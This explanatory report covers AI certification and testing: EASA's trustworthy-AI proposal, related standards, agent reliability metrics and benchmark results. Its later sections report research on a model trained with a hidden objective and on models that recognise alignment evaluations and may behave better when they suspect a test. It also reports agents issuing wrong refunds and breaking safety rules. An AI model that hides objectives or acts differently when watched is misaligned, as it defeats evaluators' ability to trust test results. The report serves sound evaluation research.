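This process addresses several problems that a single accuracy score can hide. For example, in step 7 engineers could catch damage from pruning or from storing weights with fewer digits, if they measure the properties that matter.

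In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence that the tests leave no safety gaps in the operating conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells, then checking how much data each cell contains and how stable the model is there. If each condition is divided into ten ranges, six conditions (such as distance, altitude and sun angle) give a million cells, and ten conditions give ten billion.

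No finite test set can prove that a network is correct throughout a large input space. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) therefore argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives and suggests formal proof as one way to supplement it.

### EASA's 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal is a response to the EU's AI Act and, according to EASA, should eventually support the use of AI throughout aviation.

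EASA described the proposal's main requirements to the trade publisher Halldale for its *Navigating the Runway*. On robustness, developers would have to verify the system's performance during development and monitor measurable indicators in service. They would also have to address how the system behaves on data from outside its intended operating conditions. Models could not keep learning in flight, so any update would have to go through a controlled change process. EASA would also initially limit how safety-critical an AI system could be.

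On explainability, operators would need to understand the system's limitations and be able to step in safely. EASA (2026) adds that the level of explanation should suit the situation. For instance, a pilot might need a warning that the camera's view of the runway isn't clear enough, which is more useful than a saliency map.

EASA's public descriptions of the proposal mention no common threshold for accuracy or robustness and name no particular attack. They tie the amount of evidence to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

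The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how they make decisions, and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers.

The consultation lasted three months and, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), ended in February 2026. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. But in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It reported no outcome of the consultation and did not list a second proposal among its recent publications, so probably neither had appeared by then. Waller's *EASA Artificial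 Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places this rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft that further extends its guidance to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with no human present. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

An industry standard on how to develop and certify aviation products that use AI is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft in early October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Until final rules exist, EASA can apply its guidance to individual certification projects, though it describes the 2024 edition as neither definitive nor detailed.

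### Other rules and standards

None of the documents below sets a general pass mark for accuracy or robustness.

| Document | Date and status | Does it name a test? | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since August 2024, but applies later | No | Why the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024, voluntary | No single required test | Why the requirements, data and tests make the remaining risk acceptable |
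| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, neural network robustness | Published 2021, information only | Describes statistical, formal and empirical methods | Which method suits the system |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods for robustness | Published 2023, voluntary | Yes, formal analysis | Which property to prove, and over what range of inputs |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, testing AI systems | Published 2020, information only | Describes many, including metamorphic tests and neuron coverage | Which tests to use |
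| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI-enabled devices | Draft published January 2025, recommendations | Recommends separate results for relevant patient groups | Why performance is adequate for the intended use |
| FDA, planned changes to AI-enabled devices | Final version published December 2024, recommendations | Developer specifies the tests in advance | Why each planned change would remain safe and effective |

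Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. They must also address adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article doesn't specify an attack or limit how much it can change the input, so a developer could make a network look more robust by choosing a weak attack. The article also suggests achieving robustness through redundancy, meaning backup systems. European standards bodies are drafting standards that should make the requirements more precise.

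Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, because the EU regulates them under separate laws. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account in those laws, which is why EASA wrote its proposal.

The European Commission originally said that most high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. It proposed a delay in November 2025, and governments were still commenting on the text in March 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide, the new date of 2 December 2027 for some obligations would replace the original one in time only if the change became law before 2 August 2026. Developers should therefore check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

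**Road vehicles.** ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a camera that stops working, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a detector missing a person in unusual clothes. It adds guidance on the data, training and testing of AI components, and calls for an assurance argument much like SMIRK's. It does not set an acceptable miss rate, so the carmaker has to derive one from the hazards of the particular vehicle.

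**Testing standards.** The ISO/IEC documents are more specific about methods, but a test's inclusion in them doesn't show that it works. For example, TR 29119-11 includes neuron coverage, although most later experiments found that it predicts errors poorly. In 2025 ISO and IEC added TS 42119-2, which explains how to apply their general software testing standards to AI.

**Medical devices.** The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends confidence intervals and a plan for monitoring the device in use. Separate results for each hospital could have exposed the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier.

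The guidance on planned changes covers retraining. A developer can ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists the intended changes, the tests for each one and the results it must achieve. The developer can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application each time. Because the plan sets the required results in advance, the developer has less room to choose a convenient threshold after testing.

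### Would fixed thresholds be better?

Critics can argue that such rules produce paperwork without proof, because a developer can choose the requirements, the tests and the pass marks, then argue persuasively for all three. Willers and colleagues, whom Borg and colleagues cite, consider it an open question how to decide whether a safety case has sufficiently addressed a particular concern.

SMIRK provides some evidence for this criticism. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements, engineers who had not developed the model tested it, and the safety case went through peer review. Even so, in the published version, one result was judged against the wrong limit and the construction worker was overlooked.

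The usual argument against a fixed threshold is that it would be arbitrary across different uses. A requirement to classify 93% of images correctly can't be applied to the system in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), which outputs a weight. Even among pedestrian detectors, the tolerable miss rate depends on the rest of the car. Accuracy under attack matters far more for a content filter than for a protected camera. Developers might also tune their systems to pass the official test, as they can with any benchmark.

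This is a good argument against setting one number for every system, but each system can still have its own fixed limits. The written limits make SMIRK's problems visible. A reader can tell that 2.3% is too high only because the requirement sets a limit of 1%. The construction worker was easier to overlook because the requirement about appearance had no number.

Regulators could therefore let developers propose thresholds but require them to do so before testing, with separate limits for important subgroups. They could also specify parts of the test method without setting a required score. For example, they could require developers to report how much an attack may change the input and to include an attack designed for the particular defence. The FDA's guidance on planned changes already does some of this, although it covers only updates.

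Someone outside the company also needs to see the detailed results. The problems with SMIRK are easy to find because its developers published the number of misses for each group. Most companies would probably be less open. Even for a simulator, Borg and colleagues found that industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the project largely removed the record of who contributed what. An assessor who receives only the finished argument and a few average scores would be unlikely to notice the construction worker.

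## Does the gap persist in language models and agents?

Language models and agents also do better on benchmarks than in use, and unlike the pedestrian detector, they can give different answers to the same input. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it can get a question wrong that it answered correctly before.

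An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. A small difference in an early step can change every step after it.

Open-ended answers also make the oracle problem worse. Many emails can explain a refund correctly, so testers can't just compare an agent's email with a stored answer. They may check only the result, such as the amount refunded, or have another language model grade the text, but then that model's errors affect the score.

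### One success rate, two different agents

Suppose two agents each try ten tasks five times. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B solves each task three times out of five.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% | 100% |
| Tasks solved every time | 60% | 0% |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. An airline could give agent A the six tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but it couldn't let agent B handle any task unsupervised.

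### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures covering four aspects of reliability, which it takes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
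| | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
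| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, which is the ability to separate successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it got wrong. Its Brier score (here one minus the mean squared error, so higher is better) is 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, the score would rise to 0.97.

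Outcome consistency depends on p̂, the share of runs in which the agent solves a task:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

For a task solved in four of five runs, p̂ is 0.8 and the consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Consistency is 1 if all five runs succeed or all fail, and 0.04 if two or three succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks, so agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04.

The formula for outcome consistency in the February 2026 preprint gave every mixed result the same value, so four successes in five counted as no more consistent than three. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the final conference version. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier draft, reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which predate the correction and aren't comparable with the new ones.

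Five runs is also a small number for this measure. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks would have four or five matching outcomes by luck.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which is measured only by the Brier score. The team left safety out so that good results elsewhere could not hide rare disasters. However, the separate safety score is also an average. An agent that does minor harm (weight 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as an agent that does the most serious kind of harm (weight 1) in 2.5% of tasks.

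### Results for 15 models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service and scores an agent by comparing the final state of the booking database with the correct one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

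Each agent tried each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero where possible, but the results still varied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some tool calls fail, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

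Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, and the three companies' models had similar scores. The individual measures changed in different ways:

| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no dependable gain on both benchmarks |
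| Fault and environment robustness | Close to the maximum for most models, old and new |
| Prompt robustness | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Far fewer violations, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common kind |

Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though their reliability rose less than their accuracy.

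Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's results page, identifies consistency and discrimination as the areas with little progress. The main conclusion stayed the same after an update to the earlier draft, which had covered 14 models over 18 months.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these measures. Suppose an agent solves every task and reports 95% confidence, but the answer key is wrong for a fifth of them. It will appear to be right 80% of the time and so overconfident by 15 points. When the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore asks the US standards institute to warn evaluators that such errors can distort reliability scores more than accuracy.

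### How much of the gap comes from the measures?

Some of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy in fact depend on it. By the corrected formula, an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.81 at 95%. A weak agent looks consistent because it nearly always fails. As it improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency can fall simply because it now solves some tasks some of the time.

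The Brier score has a similar dip. An agent that reports its own success rate as its confidence on every task scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.91 at 10% accuracy, 0.75 at 50% and 0.95 at 95%. Part of the slow progress on hard tasks may therefore come from the scoring. Comparing models with equal accuracy would avoid this problem.

The near-perfect fault scores are also weak evidence that agents can handle unreliable tools, because in the published procedure most failed calls recover before the agent sees an error. The team made 20% of tool calls fail, then allowed three recovery attempts with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so about 2% of all calls end in a lasting fault. In a task with ten calls, the agent would meet at least one such fault about 19% of the time.

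The τ-bench results come from just 26 tasks. If an agent consistently solves 80% of them, the 95% margin of error for its success rate on similar tasks is about ±15 points. The safety results rely on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge newer and more capable models. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks is narrow and that using a model as a judge has weaknesses.

The finding that agents often fail tasks they have already solved still holds, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability is less certain.

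### Newer agents and medical models

ShellBench tests newer models on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, and is based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

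Across all models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. About 10% of the attempts that reached the right result also broke one, and a check of the result alone would have passed them. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases.

ShellBench also shows that the software around a model, which determines what data and tools the agent can use, can greatly affect its score. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. Rabanser and colleagues used only one environment per benchmark, so their scores describe particular combinations of model and software. A company that changes the software needs to repeat the tests, because the change is a form of distribution shift.

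Models can also get the right answer without using the evidence they are supposed to need. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested six leading multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on six medical benchmarks. The models often still answered correctly when the images were removed. Trivial changes to the prompt made them switch answers, and they sometimes gave convincing but faulty reasoning.

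If a model can answer correctly without the image, its benchmark score is poor evidence that it can read scans. The model isn't necessarily using a shortcut, since the patient's history may be enough for a diagnosis. A more direct test of whether it uses the image is to substitute one that makes a different option correct. A model that keeps its old answer is ignoring the image or giving it too little weight.

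### Turning results into fixes

Companies that build products on language models often can't tell which part to repair after a bad test result. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked in areas such as healthcare, law and education, for organisations from start-ups to very large companies. Most built products around other companies' models, which they used through an online interface.

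The researchers found ten evaluation practices in their interviews. The most informal was the "vibe check", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem good. Others were more systematic, but many teams collected results that they couldn't turn into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. A wrong answer might come from the prompt, the document retrieval system, or the model itself, and the teams couldn't tell which.

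Suppose a company's chatbot gives employees the wrong holiday allowance. An engineer can paste the correct policy document into the prompt, and if the answer becomes right, the retrieval system was probably at fault. But the engineer has to run the prompt many times with and without the document, because the answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. An improvement from three correct answers in five to four in five could easily be chance.

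van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic. This is reasonable for qualities such as humour, which nobody can measure well. It is less convincing for a healthcare product that transcribes consultations, where one missing "not" can reverse a diagnosis and a tester can count such errors.

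The interviews can't show how common the problem is, but a larger study at Microsoft also found signs of it. Nahar and colleagues, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. They found that teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised use. Customers can rarely check whether a developer has done so. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety results and 23 of which had no data from outside testers.

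### Interpretability in audits before release

The practitioners in these interviews mostly had no access to the internals of the models they used. AI laboratories do, and some now use it to audit models before release. They look for patterns of internal activity linked to a concept such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Like the stripe-filter test on the pedestrian detector, this checks a suspected cause by intervening on it.

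Anthropic tested how well such audits work in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the training data also contained clues. The experiment also covered only one model, with a planted fault.

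As with attribution maps, a clean result from such an audit may mean only that the auditors looked for the wrong pattern.

### Models that suspect a test

Any estimate of a system's performance in use based on test results assumes that the system behaves the same way in both settings. A pedestrian detector cannot distinguish test images from real ones, but a language model can often infer that it is being tested because test scenarios tend to contain clues, such as invented companies or conveniently placed opportunities to misbehave.

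In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 3,000 independent tests and writes in 96% of them that it may be in a test. If only the other 120 tests are a fair guide to real use, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on the violation rate, instead of 0.1%. Even those 120 may not be typical, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

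Interpretability methods can partly check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition and repeated some of its safety tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its results. Suppressing these patterns may also have disturbed other parts of the computation, as removing layers does, so the comparison needs a control in which researchers suppress unrelated patterns.

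Another approach is to make tests more like real use, for instance by replaying real requests with simulated tools. The model is then less likely to identify the input as a test, but the tester still needs a way to check that it can't distinguish tests from real use.

### Does greater capability remove the failures?

The main objection to treating reliability as a separate problem is that better models fail less, so the problem may disappear on its own. Rabanser and colleagues agree in the extreme case, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. In their results, newer models also break fewer rules and estimate their average success rate more accurately.

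Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* provides more recent support. It introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary text and image questions. A model succeeds on a question only if it also answers slight variations correctly every time. Google reports that leading models improved significantly over the previous six months. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a top score of 92.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

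A small error rate can produce a difference that looks this large. A model with a 99% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting all eight of eight independent attempts right. A score for perfect consistency therefore means little without the number of attempts. The questions are also much easier than most work that companies give to agents.

A study of ChatGPT found that consistency can improve faster than accuracy. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that Cicek and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked the free version of ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. They did this in 2024 and again in 2025.

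| | 2024 (GPT-3.5) | 2025 (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The share of hypotheses answered correctly in all ten runs rose by 6.6 points, nearly twice the gain in accuracy. But the last row shows that this improvement isn't necessarily useful. The 2025 model got only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses right, so it could reach 80% overall only if at least 76% of all the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "supported" would therefore be right in all ten runs for at least 76% of the hypotheses, compared with 72.9% for the model.

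Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms. A straight line through their earlier results would reach 100% in about three years. They reject this forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, but it is not a result of their experiments.

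They estimate that unpredictable errors would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 errors a day at 99% accuracy, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%. A coding assistant can be much less accurate if a programmer reviews its suggestions and catches the mistakes, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, each error reaches a customer.
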